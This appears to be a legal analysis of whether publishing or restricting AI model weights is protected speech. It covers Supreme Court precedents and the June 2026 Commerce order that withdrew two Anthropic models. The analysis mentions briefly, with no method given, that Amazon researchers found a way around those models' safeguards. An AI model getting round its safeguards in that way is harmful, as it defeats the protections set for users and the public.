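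It is also unclear who is communicating with whom. When the laboratory shares the weights with researchers who will study them, one group of people is giving information to another, which supports First Amendment coverage. When anyone else uses the model, the laboratory supplies it and the user supplies the questions, so either might be the speaker, and the laboratory would do well to argue both possibilities.

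Krause's fourth consideration, the purpose of the code, is hard to apply to language models because their function is to produce language. Mark and Scher reply that engineers do not discuss weights one number at a time, but this concerns how people build a model rather than what it is for. Krause's consideration favours the laboratory if the model mainly writes and converses, and the government if it mainly operates other software.

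Finally, a judge would ask what the code communicates. The file alone communicates almost nothing. When run, it can produce nearly any message and its opposite, so the laboratory could not easily name the idea it wanted to express. Paradis compares a model to a photograph, which shows the world from a point of view. The comparison is convincing for the chatbot that the Chinese Communist Party built to represent "Xi Jinping Thought", but less so for a general-purpose model. This probably favours the government unless the judge counts the model's outputs as part of what the code communicates.

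A judge could reasonably decide either way, but the laboratory has the burden of proof and would begin at a slight disadvantage. It could avoid Defense Distributed's mistake by describing who downloads the file, what they do with it and what they publish. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. That is true of code with an evident human audience, but much less certain for weights.

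A Supreme Court win for the gun company Defense Distributed might not settle whether releasing model weights is protected speech. Its petition with the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) concerns only "communicative" code, and the government could still argue that weights are not communicative.

### Speech, conduct and labels

Trevino and Nikolich call the release of model weights conduct, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) shows that officials could not avoid this inquiry just by using that label. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, offered only talk therapy. The state barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Two lower courts refused to block the law because they thought it regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally.

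In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed 8–1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles's speech did not become conduct "just because the State may call it that". A court has to ask whether the law regulates speech in the case before it, even if the law mostly regulates conduct in other cases.

NetChoice, the trade group that brought the *Moody* case, declared that the "labeling game" was over. That is a fair reading for words but goes too far for weights, because Chiles was plainly talking to her clients, while the parties in the laboratory's case would disagree about whether the file is speech at all. "Speech" is also a label, and neither side could win with a label alone, whether the laboratory repeated that code is speech or the government called the release an export.

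*Chiles* would matter more if a court decided that the First Amendment covers model weights. Gorsuch described two situations in which the government may treat a restriction on speech as incidental to regulating conduct. In one, the speech is closely tied to a crime, like an offer to sell contraband. Posting weights publicly lacks that close tie, because most people will use them lawfully. In the other, the government restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. An ordinance against outdoor fires, for example, may stop a protester from burning a flag. The government would want its rule on weights to resemble the fire ordinance.

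### Training computation and what a model can say

A rule based on training computation is fairly close to content-neutral, because it would treat a model trained on poetry the same as one trained on chemistry. A court following *Junger* and *Corley* would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to it.

Paradis disagrees. He compares limits on a model's size to limits on the resolution of images or the tone of music, and thinks all of them would face strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court's treatment of music suggests otherwise. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), New York City required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use its sound equipment and technician. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the rule because the city wanted to control noise, not what anyone played.

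A laboratory challenging a ban on releasing the weights of large models could distinguish *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), in which the Court upheld New York City's control of concert sound, because bands could still perform under that rule. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Court struck down a ban on nearly all signs at people's homes, even assuming that the ban was content-neutral, because it closed off an important means of expression. A complete ban on releasing the weights of large models might do the same, although users could still reach some of those models remotely.

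The government's reasons can make even a computation rule content-based, so much would depend on which danger officials cited. If they said that large models can break into computers when connected to the right tools, the harm would come from what the software does, as it did with the DVD program in *Corley*. If they said that a model would teach people to grow a pathogen, the harm would depend on someone reading and understanding the text, and the laboratory would compare that learning to the listener's reaction in *Boos*.

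To enforce a rule about what a model can say, such as a ban on releasing any model that explains how to make a biological weapon, officials would have to ask the model for the instructions and judge its answers. A court that considered the model's outputs speech would normally apply strict scrutiny to such a rule.

Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles* gives the government an argument for less strict scrutiny. She wrote that a content-based law raises a harder question when it does not favour one viewpoint. The Court has sometimes relaxed its scrutiny of such laws when there was no realistic possibility that officials were suppressing ideas. A ban on recipes for pathogens fits that description quite well. But Kagan was writing about health care, and only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined her. Her reasoning also would not support a rule against models that express a disfavoured political opinion.

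The computation rule would probably face the easier First Amendment test, but it matches the danger less closely. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and the other signers quoted the researcher Rishi Bommasani, who wrote in 2023 that nobody had shown that computation reliably predicts how models perform on risk evaluations. A rule based on dangerous abilities would exempt a large but harmless model.

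Congress could use a threshold to decide which models need testing, then ban the release of those that can break into a practice network. That test would measure what a model can do rather than the content of its output. This approach would work less well for biological weapons, because the danger comes largely from the information a model provides. The government would probably have to defend a rule on biological weapons as a restriction on content, with evidence that the model gives people significantly more help than they could get from a library or the internet.

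## Humanitarian Law Project and TikTok: speech limits upheld for national security

In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010) and TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court rejected First Amendment challenges to federal laws largely because it accepted the government's predictions about foreign threats. Lawyers defending an AI restriction would rely heavily on both decisions. The decisions help the government most on questions of fact, such as how likely a harm is, and much less on whether it may stop someone from publishing to the world.

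### Teaching international law to the PKK

The Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a statute that makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a foreign group that the Secretary of State has designated a terrorist organisation. Support includes money and weapons, as well as "training", which Congress defined as teaching a specific skill, and "expert advice or assistance", which means advice drawn from scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge.

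The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish government, how to resolve disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. Other plaintiffs wanted to support the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka. All feared prosecution, although none wanted to promote violence. The statute requires only that the speaker know the group is designated a terrorist organization or commits terrorism. This is weaker than the intent or knowledge required by the federal law on bomb-making instructions, so the case matters to anyone drafting an AI statute that would apply to well-meaning researchers.

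The government argued that the statute regulated conduct and should face only intermediate scrutiny. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed because whether the plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on what they said. The statute made it a crime to teach the group a specific skill but not to share general knowledge. Roberts therefore applied "a more demanding standard", though he never called it strict scrutiny.

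The government still won, by six votes to three. The plaintiffs had argued that teaching peaceful methods could not advance terrorism. The majority answered that help with a group's lawful work frees its other resources for violence and gives the group legitimacy, which helps it recruit and raise funds. The majority relied on Congress's finding that these groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution to them assists that conduct, and on a State Department official's sworn statement that the groups do not separate their peaceful work from their violent work. Roberts added that the PKK might use peace talks to buy time before new attacks.

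Roberts acknowledged that much of this was prediction. He wrote that officials must often act on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence", and that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". But he deferred to the government only on facts. The Supreme Court does not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment, even when national security is at stake.

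### Coordinated help and independent advocacy

The majority read the statute to cover only speech to a listed group, under its direction or in coordination with it. The plaintiffs could still praise the PKK in print, even join it, and lobby Congress on behalf of the Kurds. Roberts cited several signs that Congress had respected free speech, including the limited list of groups, their right to challenge a listing in court and the narrow definitions. He called the freedom to speak independently the most important of these signs. He also wrote that the Court "in no way" suggested that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the government showed that such speech benefits terrorists.

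Justice Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor. He accepted that fighting terrorism is a compelling interest but asked how stopping these lessons would serve it. A group can spend a clinic's money on a bomb, but it is hard to see how it could use a lesson on petitioning the United Nations for violence. The official's statement concerned funds and goods, and the majority's evidence about peace talks came from a book that the government had not mentioned. Breyer would have required proof that the speakers knew or intended that their speech would assist terrorist acts.

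Breyer also argued that the legitimacy theory had no natural limit, since an independent supporter probably gives a group more legitimacy than someone working with it. The majority replied that Congress had set a limit by leaving independent speech alone. That does not really answer his point, because the majority did not show that the harm stops at the same limit. This weakness may help an AI laboratory. If the line between independent and coordinated speech does not depend on how dangerous the speech is, a court that follows *Humanitarian Law Project* has a reason to protect independent speech even when it is as harmful as coordinated speech.

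### The law against TikTok

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a statute aimed at TikTok, a video app with more than 170 million American users. The app's parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China. The statute barred companies from distributing or maintaining the app in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it to an owner free of Chinese control. Nobody disputed that a sale was commercially impossible in the time allowed, so the statute amounted to a ban.

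The Court ruled unanimously one week after oral argument. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the challengers had asked for an emergency injunction, and the Justices treated the request as a petition to hear the case. In an unsigned opinion, the Justices cautioned that their analysis should be read narrowly because they had ruled quickly and the technology was new.

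The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. The statute regulated who controlled a company, and the Court knew of no case that had treated such a rule as a direct restriction on expression. It acknowledged that an effective ban would burden users' speech, but said it had never set out a clear framework for laws that burden speakers indirectly by regulating something else. Justice Sotomayor thought existing cases plainly required First Amendment review. A government lawyer could use the Court's hesitation to argue that a rule on model weights also regulates something other than speech, but the comparison is imperfect because a ban on posting weights regulates publishing directly.

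The Court then chose intermediate scrutiny because the statute did not refer to what anyone said on TikTok, and because the government justified it by the need to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data, a goal unrelated to the content of videos. The Court contrasted the statute with the ban in *Humanitarian Law Project*, which depended on the function of the speech.

The Court also noted that TikTok could not escape the statute by changing its speech. That gives courts another way to distinguish a computation threshold from a rule about a model's output. A laboratory can comply with a ban on models that provide instructions for making a pathogen by training its model not to provide them, but changing the model's answers would not exempt it from a computation threshold.

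The government also justified the TikTok law by arguing that China might secretly alter which videos Americans saw. The challengers said this justification concerned content and so required strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court avoided the question by finding that Congress would have passed the law to address data collection alone. Officials could try the same approach to defend an AI law motivated by fears of both hacking and dangerous instructions, but they would need a legislative record showing that Congress would have passed it to address hacking alone.

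### The evidence the Court accepted

The public record contained no proof that China had used TikTok to obtain Americans' data. The Court accepted the threat on other evidence:

- TikTok collected a great deal of information, including users' locations and, if they allowed it, everything in their phone contacts.
- Chinese law required ByteDance to assist intelligence work and gave the Chinese government access to the company's data.
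- China had spent years gathering large datasets on Americans.
- ByteDance had declined to agree to stop sending American data to China to train its recommendation algorithm.

TikTok replied that China had better ways to spy. The Court held that the government's prediction was sufficient because it was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. It also refused to strike down the law merely because milder measures, such as limits on data sharing, might have worked.

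The Court did not rely on the classified evidence that the government had also filed. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, said judges should not consider evidence that the other side could not see. He doubted that the law was content-neutral, but thought it served a compelling interest and that officials had spent years exploring alternatives. In a case about AI restrictions, the government would therefore be wise to put test results on the public record. That would be difficult when the evidence is a method that officials want to keep secret, as with the 2026 encryption findings.

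The claim that the threat was urgent deserves some scepticism in hindsight. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law during 2025, and the app stayed available. This does not prove that the prediction was wrong, but a laboratory could fairly ask a court to examine the next claim of urgency more closely.

### Foreign organisations and American readers

ByteDance could not claim First Amendment protection for its own expression in China. The Court cited *Agency for Int'l Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), which concerned American grants to fight HIV abroad. Congress required recipients to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In 2013 the Court held that this condition violated the free-speech rights of American organisations. In the 2020 case, those organisations sought the same protection for their foreign affiliates and lost 5–3. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned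 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution, and that a separately incorporated affiliate is a separate legal person.

The 2013 ruling remained in force, so the American organisations kept their own right to refuse the policy. An American laboratory also keeps its rights when most of the people downloading its files live abroad, because the case depends on the speaker's identity and location rather than the audience's. Kavanaugh also noted that foreign citizens inside the United States may have some constitutional rights. This matters to AI research because many authors on an American laboratory's paper may be foreign nationals working in California.

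The First Amendment also protects readers. If the government blocked Americans from downloading a model posted by a laboratory in China, the laboratory would have no First Amendment claim, but Americans who wanted the model could still sue, as Corliss Lamont did over his Chinese magazine. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court listed the right to receive information among the interests it recognised, although the users lost.

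However, Breyer warned in dissent that the ruling could "seriously impede the countless American speakers who communicate overseas" through foreign affiliates, as Howe (2020) reported in *Opinion analysis*. This is a real concern for a news network with foreign bureaus, but a smaller one for a laboratory, which can publish from its American headquarters.

### Posting weights for everyone

A laboratory that posts model weights on a public website does not coordinate with anyone, choose a recipient or take direction from a foreign group, so the release resembles the independent speech that Roberts deliberately left out of his ruling. If the laboratory instead tuned a model for the PKK or taught its members how to use one, *Humanitarian Law Project* would strongly support a prosecution, and the existing statute might already cover that conduct.

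Government lawyers would answer that Roberts meant advocacy when he wrote about independent speech, and that model weights are not advocacy. They could add that his argument about interchangeable support applies better to weights than to lessons in international law. A model that can help a company find flaws in its own software can also help a criminal find flaws in someone else's, and once the weights are released, nobody can allow the first use and prevent the second.

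This argument is reasonable, but the majority also relied on Congress's finding that the recipients were tainted by their criminal conduct. Congress had not found that the lessons would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Most people who download a model have no criminal purpose. To defend an open-release ban on this reasoning, the government would have to show that the few dangerous users pose enough risk to justify withholding the model from everyone else.

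The size of the predicted harm could be the government's best argument for restricting AI models and research. Evidence in *Humanitarian Law Project* attributed more than 22,000 deaths to the PKK's insurgency, and a model that helped someone start a pandemic could cause far more. But no Justice in that case disputed the weight of the government's interest, and even Breyer, who dissented, called it compelling. The Justices disagreed about the connection between the speech and the harm. A larger catastrophe does not by itself strengthen that connection, although judges may in practice demand less proof when the stakes are higher.

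*Humanitarian Law Project* comes closer to a precedent for restraining speech over a speculative risk than Mark and Scher suggest, because the Court allowed criminal penalties for speech based on a prediction. But the case did not involve an order against publication, which must meet the much stricter test discussed earlier, and the PKK's past violence was well documented.

Courts may also defer less about AI than about terrorism. Roberts deferred partly because information about secretive groups is hard to get and officials know more about them than judges do. Officials have a similar advantage in predicting what a hostile government would do with a stolen or published model, but less of an advantage in judging what the model can do, because the laboratory built it and independent researchers can test it. If those experts contradicted the government on a technical point, a judge would have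 good reason to weigh the evidence rather than defer.

### Whether a treaty strengthens the evidence

The majority in *Humanitarian Law Project* also reasoned that support for the PKK would anger Turkey, a NATO member, and undermine the cooperation needed to prevent attacks. Congress had found that fighting terrorism requires such cooperation, citing treaties on crimes such as hostage-taking and aircraft sabotage, and the majority accepted that finding. The Supreme Court therefore counted a foreign government's reaction in favour of a restriction on speech, which makes this passage the nearest precedent for defending an AI law with an international agreement. It did not say that a treaty changes the First Amendment test, a question it had left undecided in *Boos*.

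Besides serving as evidence of the danger, an agreement could make the American restriction more effective, because each country's restraint may depend on the others'. If an American laboratory posts a powerful model, China might stop restraining its own laboratories, and other partners might follow. The harm from the American release would then include the harm from any foreign releases it provoked.

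This reciprocity argument is probably more useful to the government than the agreement's value as evidence. It strengthens the reply that the agreement keeps comparable foreign models off the internet. The government can also use it against proposals for a milder rule, such as testing before release, because its partners might not honor their commitments in return for a milder rule. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government might need to show only that the restriction works better than having none and is not substantially broader than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, it would have to prove that a milder rule would fail, which would require evidence of what its partners would accept.

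Courts also defer most readily to predictions about foreign governments. Even Breyer conceded that officials might deserve deference about relations with Turkey, but he wrote that other nations' displeasure "cannot in and of itself carry the day". Otherwise, a foreign government could create a reason to silence Americans merely by threatening to leave an agreement. A court could guard against this by asking what would happen after the partner left. If more dangerous models would be released, the government may try to prevent that harm, but diplomatic irritation alone would not be enough. The majority's reasoning is compatible with that limit, since the majority treated strained alliances as a cause of more terrorism.

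Agreement among governments is weaker evidence that the danger exists. A country with less advanced laboratories may sign because the agreement slows the leading country. A government that already censors research gives up little by promising to restrict it. If twenty governments all relied on the same American test results, their agreement would reflect only one technical judgment. The laboratory would also quote the July 2026 Asia-Pacific statement in favour of secure open-source models and ask what had changed since.

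The government would have a stronger case if it showed that its partners had tested models themselves, reached similar results and accepted real sacrifices at home. It would also have to keep showing that they were complying. If a partner let one of its own laboratories post a comparable model, the American laboratory could return to court and argue that the ban no longer secured any foreign restraint. Officials might answer that a single breach does not end an agreement, and a judge would probably accept that argument for the first breach or two.

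## The June 2026 order that withdrew two Anthropic models

For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreigners from accessing two Anthropic AI models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. The order did not carry out a treaty, but a President who had signed an AI agreement and could not get Congress to pass a statute would probably use the same powers.

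### The 2025 rule on model weights

Commerce first tried to control model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule mainly concerned advanced chips, but it also added the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to the department's list of controlled items, as entry 4E091. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most foreign recipients, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and some close allies.

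The entry did not cover published weights because officials had concluded that, for the time being, the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. They also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since withholding it from foreigners would achieve little. The rule therefore restricted private transfers but not publication, which is almost the opposite of what the imagined agreement would require.

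In May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Commerce needed a different legal basis to restrict Anthropic's models a year later.

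### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was a version of a more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5. The company considered Fable 5 safe for general use, but only a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, "until further notice", and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Violations of the export statute can bring up to twenty years in prison (Business Law Today, *Current Month (June 2026)*, 2026).

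Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something the general rules may not restrict. The letter came from Commerce, not President Trump, although EFF and the headline on Hale's *'Way out of line'* (2026) called it an executive order. Trump had signed an executive order on AI ten days earlier, which expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models.

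The ban covered everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, with narrow exceptions, including students and engineers on visas and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and shut off both models for all customers the same day. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

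Lutnick did not explain the danger. Press accounts traced the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already publicly known flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive quoted in Brown's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, thought the order was "way out of line" with what the Amazon report contained. A later account, from a single source, attributed the order partly to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that officials had never raised this concern with the company, according to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026).

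On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than a hundred American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By the end of the month the company had added safeguards against the technique Amazon had found. A letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

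### Whether remote access is an export

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground.

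The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that the Act requires before Commerce identifies such a technology.

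Both provisions also apply only to exports and similar transfers, and remote customers of Fable 5 never received its weights. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that Anthropic probably has not exported anything to them.

For a foreigner inside the United States, the government has to rely on the deemed export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. Commerce explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Three of the department's advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 and still on its website in June 2026, treated remote use of cloud software as a service outside its rules. Congress was then considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks this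 power now. The inference is fair but not strong, since Congress sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt.

Commerce's most plausible reply involves distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. Officials could argue that access amounts to release if it lets a rival rebuild much of the model. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from it.

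The comparison with object code is good but incomplete. Sending object code abroad is still an export, so the comparison helps only with foreigners in the United States. Distillation may also work much better than reverse engineering. A stronger objection to the order is that hardly any customers distil a model. A limit on suspicious mass querying would have addressed the problem without cutting off a Canadian who used Fable 5 to draft letters.

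Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. Instructions for writing certain hacking tools might qualify. This theory avoids the puzzle about release, because the customer plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. An order based on this theory would also be much easier to attack as content-based, because it would depend on the information in the answers.

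The order was easier to justify as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who worked directly with the weights, because someone who can copy the weights has much more access than a customer does.

The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the published exclusion because so many people used its software. This seems doubtful, since Anthropic had kept the weights secret and could hardly argue both that customers never received the model and that it had published the model to them.

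Most of these difficulties would disappear under the hypothetical agreement, which bans open release, because a foreigner who downloads a weights file has certainly received it. But the laboratory could then credibly claim the exclusion for published material, unless Commerce had amended that exclusion first.

### Legion's lawsuit and the Berman Amendment

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company cannot later win back the ground it loses during a suspension.

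Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The emergency powers act, the basis for most American sanctions, contains a limit known as the Berman Amendment, which Congress added in 1988 and strengthened in 1994. The amendment bars the President from using the act to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. Legion argued in its complaint that the amendment protected Fable 5.

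In 2020 two federal judges relied on the amendment to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, because the ban would have indirectly restricted the exchange of videos and other informational materials. One of those judges sat in the court where Legion brought its case.

Legion still had a difficult argument. The amendment limits the emergency powers act, but Lutnick had cited the export statute, which has no equivalent limit. The amendment also does not protect some material that the government controls under older export law. The Treasury Department, which administers sanctions, reads the amendment to protect only materials that already exist at the time of the transaction, and a model's answer does not exist until someone asks for it. Legion could have replied that the model already existed, but Legion was not receiving the model itself.

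A laboratory that wanted to publish a finished paper or weights file would have a much better claim. If a President tried to carry out an AI agreement through emergency powers, the Berman Amendment would very probably protect the paper. It might also protect the weights, since a judge could decide that a file of numbers is information without deciding whether it is speech. But the protection is only statutory, so Congress could remove it in the same law that implemented the agreement.

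No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped its suit after the models became available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a man sued over his place on the No Fly List, and the government took him off it. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed because officials had not shown that they would not put him back. Commerce likewise gave no public assurance that it would not send Anthropic another letter. But a small company whose software is working again has little reason to pay for a test case, and officials can avoid a ruling by backing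 down early, much as they did over encryption.

### The prior-restraint objection

The order had most of the features that trouble courts when the government licenses speech. Anthropic needed advance permission, and Lutnick set no public standard for granting it and no end date for the restriction. The export statute also limits judicial review. If the First Amendment covers what Anthropic was providing, the order falls well short of the safeguards that *Freedman* requires. EFF objected on similar grounds, calling export controls "especially suspect" when officials impose them without clear and fair standards.

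It is less certain that the First Amendment covers remote access. The best argument that it does relies on the customers' own right to receive what the model writes. Foreigners abroad have no such right, but the Supreme Court recognised in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) that foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech. Every American customer also lost access.

*Reno v. ACLU* (1997) suggests that the government could not fully defend the order by saying it never asked Anthropic to cut off Americans. The Supreme Court struck down a law against sending indecent material to minors online, partly because most websites had no practical way to check ages and so would have had to silence speech between adults. A court could reason similarly about an order if a company's only way to obey it immediately is to cut off everyone. The argument would weaken as checks improve. In *Free Speech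 Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, applying only intermediate scrutiny. An AI company with a working system for verifying nationality would therefore have a weaker complaint than Anthropic had in June.

The government's best answer is that it was controlling a hacking tool, not ideas, so a judge should apply intermediate scrutiny and defer to officials on the foreign threat, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*. Officials could add that they had to act before they were sure because, as Hoefer puts it, "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated."

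That last point is much stronger for weights than for remote access. Anthropic could cut off a customer at any time, as it showed by cutting off all of them in a day. The lasting harm would come from whatever attackers had already found or copied. Officials would also have to explain why Americans could keep using a model they considered too dangerous for Canadians to use. They could truthfully answer that export law does not let them restrict Americans, but that does less to explain why they feared foreign use.

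A court might have decided the case on the evidence. Hoefer distinguishes restricting a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do from restricting any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic was in effect arguing for the first approach, and so were the House members when they asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability. If those models did, withholding Fable 5 from foreigners achieved very little. In *TikTok* the government could rely on years of negotiations and an act of Congress, whereas in June 2026 the product was three days old and the government had an outside company's report, which it did not publish.

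An agreement would fix some of these weaknesses. It could set a standard for every laboratory and give a reason for it, and implementing legislation could add deadlines and a route to court. Anthropic objected to the way officials had acted, but said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in a statute.

### The voluntary framework

Trump's executive order of 2 June promised a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government test advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

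On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it was acting at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what had happened to Anthropic.

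This matters for an international agreement because only a few American companies can train the largest models. A President who had promised other countries that these companies would withhold their model weights could keep much of that promise without a statute, by asking the companies to do so.

The leading case on such requests is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from harmful reading. The commission could not ban anything or punish anyone, but it wrote to book distributors on official notepaper, listing titles it considered objectionable. It thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them of its duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done about the listed books. One distributor stopped selling them and returned its unsold copies.

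Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. Justice Brennan wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", and he treated the scheme as a prior restraint without any of the usual safeguards. Although the distributor had complied and did not sue, the publishers could, because the pressure on the distributor was keeping their books from readers.

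*NRA v. Vullo* applied the same principle to pressure on insurers. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. Courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

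Some of these considerations point to coercion in OpenAI's case. Commerce had just shown that it could shut down a model overnight, and Altman's remark suggests that the company would have preferred to go ahead. But no public account reports an explicit threat, and OpenAI described the delay as a short-term step toward a broad launch. A company may also agree to wait because it wants good relations with the government or shares its worries. On this evidence, a court could find that the government pressured OpenAI, but probably not that it coerced the company.

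A second difficulty is that Vullo's alleged purpose was to punish the NRA for its advocacy, whereas the officials who asked OpenAI to wait were apparently worried about hacking. Both precedents concern protected speech, so a laboratory would still have to show that releasing a model qualifies. Protected speech would be much easier to show if officials pressured the laboratory to withhold a research paper, or if they made approval depend on a model's political answers. The Center for American Progress fears the latter could happen in secret.

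If the laboratory chose not to sue, outsiders would struggle to bring the case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued over federal pressure on the companies that had removed their posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to cause them further harm. A scientist who wanted a laboratory's unreleased weights would likewise have to show that the government, rather than the laboratory's own policy, was responsible for withholding them, which would be especially hard if the framework and the government's requests stayed secret.

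### Anthropic v. Department of War

Anthropic was already in court with the government over another dispute. It had refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In late February and early March 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

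On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she held that officials had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising the government. She cited Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic had "delivered a master class in arrogance" and an internal memorandum that justified the designation partly by the company's hostility in the press. The department had praised Claude for years while the same usage restrictions were in force.

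The protected speech in the litigation was what Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said about the safe use of AI. Lin did not decide whether AI models are speech, though some commentators cite the litigation in arguments about that question. The ruling would have been much the same if the company had made aircraft engines and criticised how the military used them.

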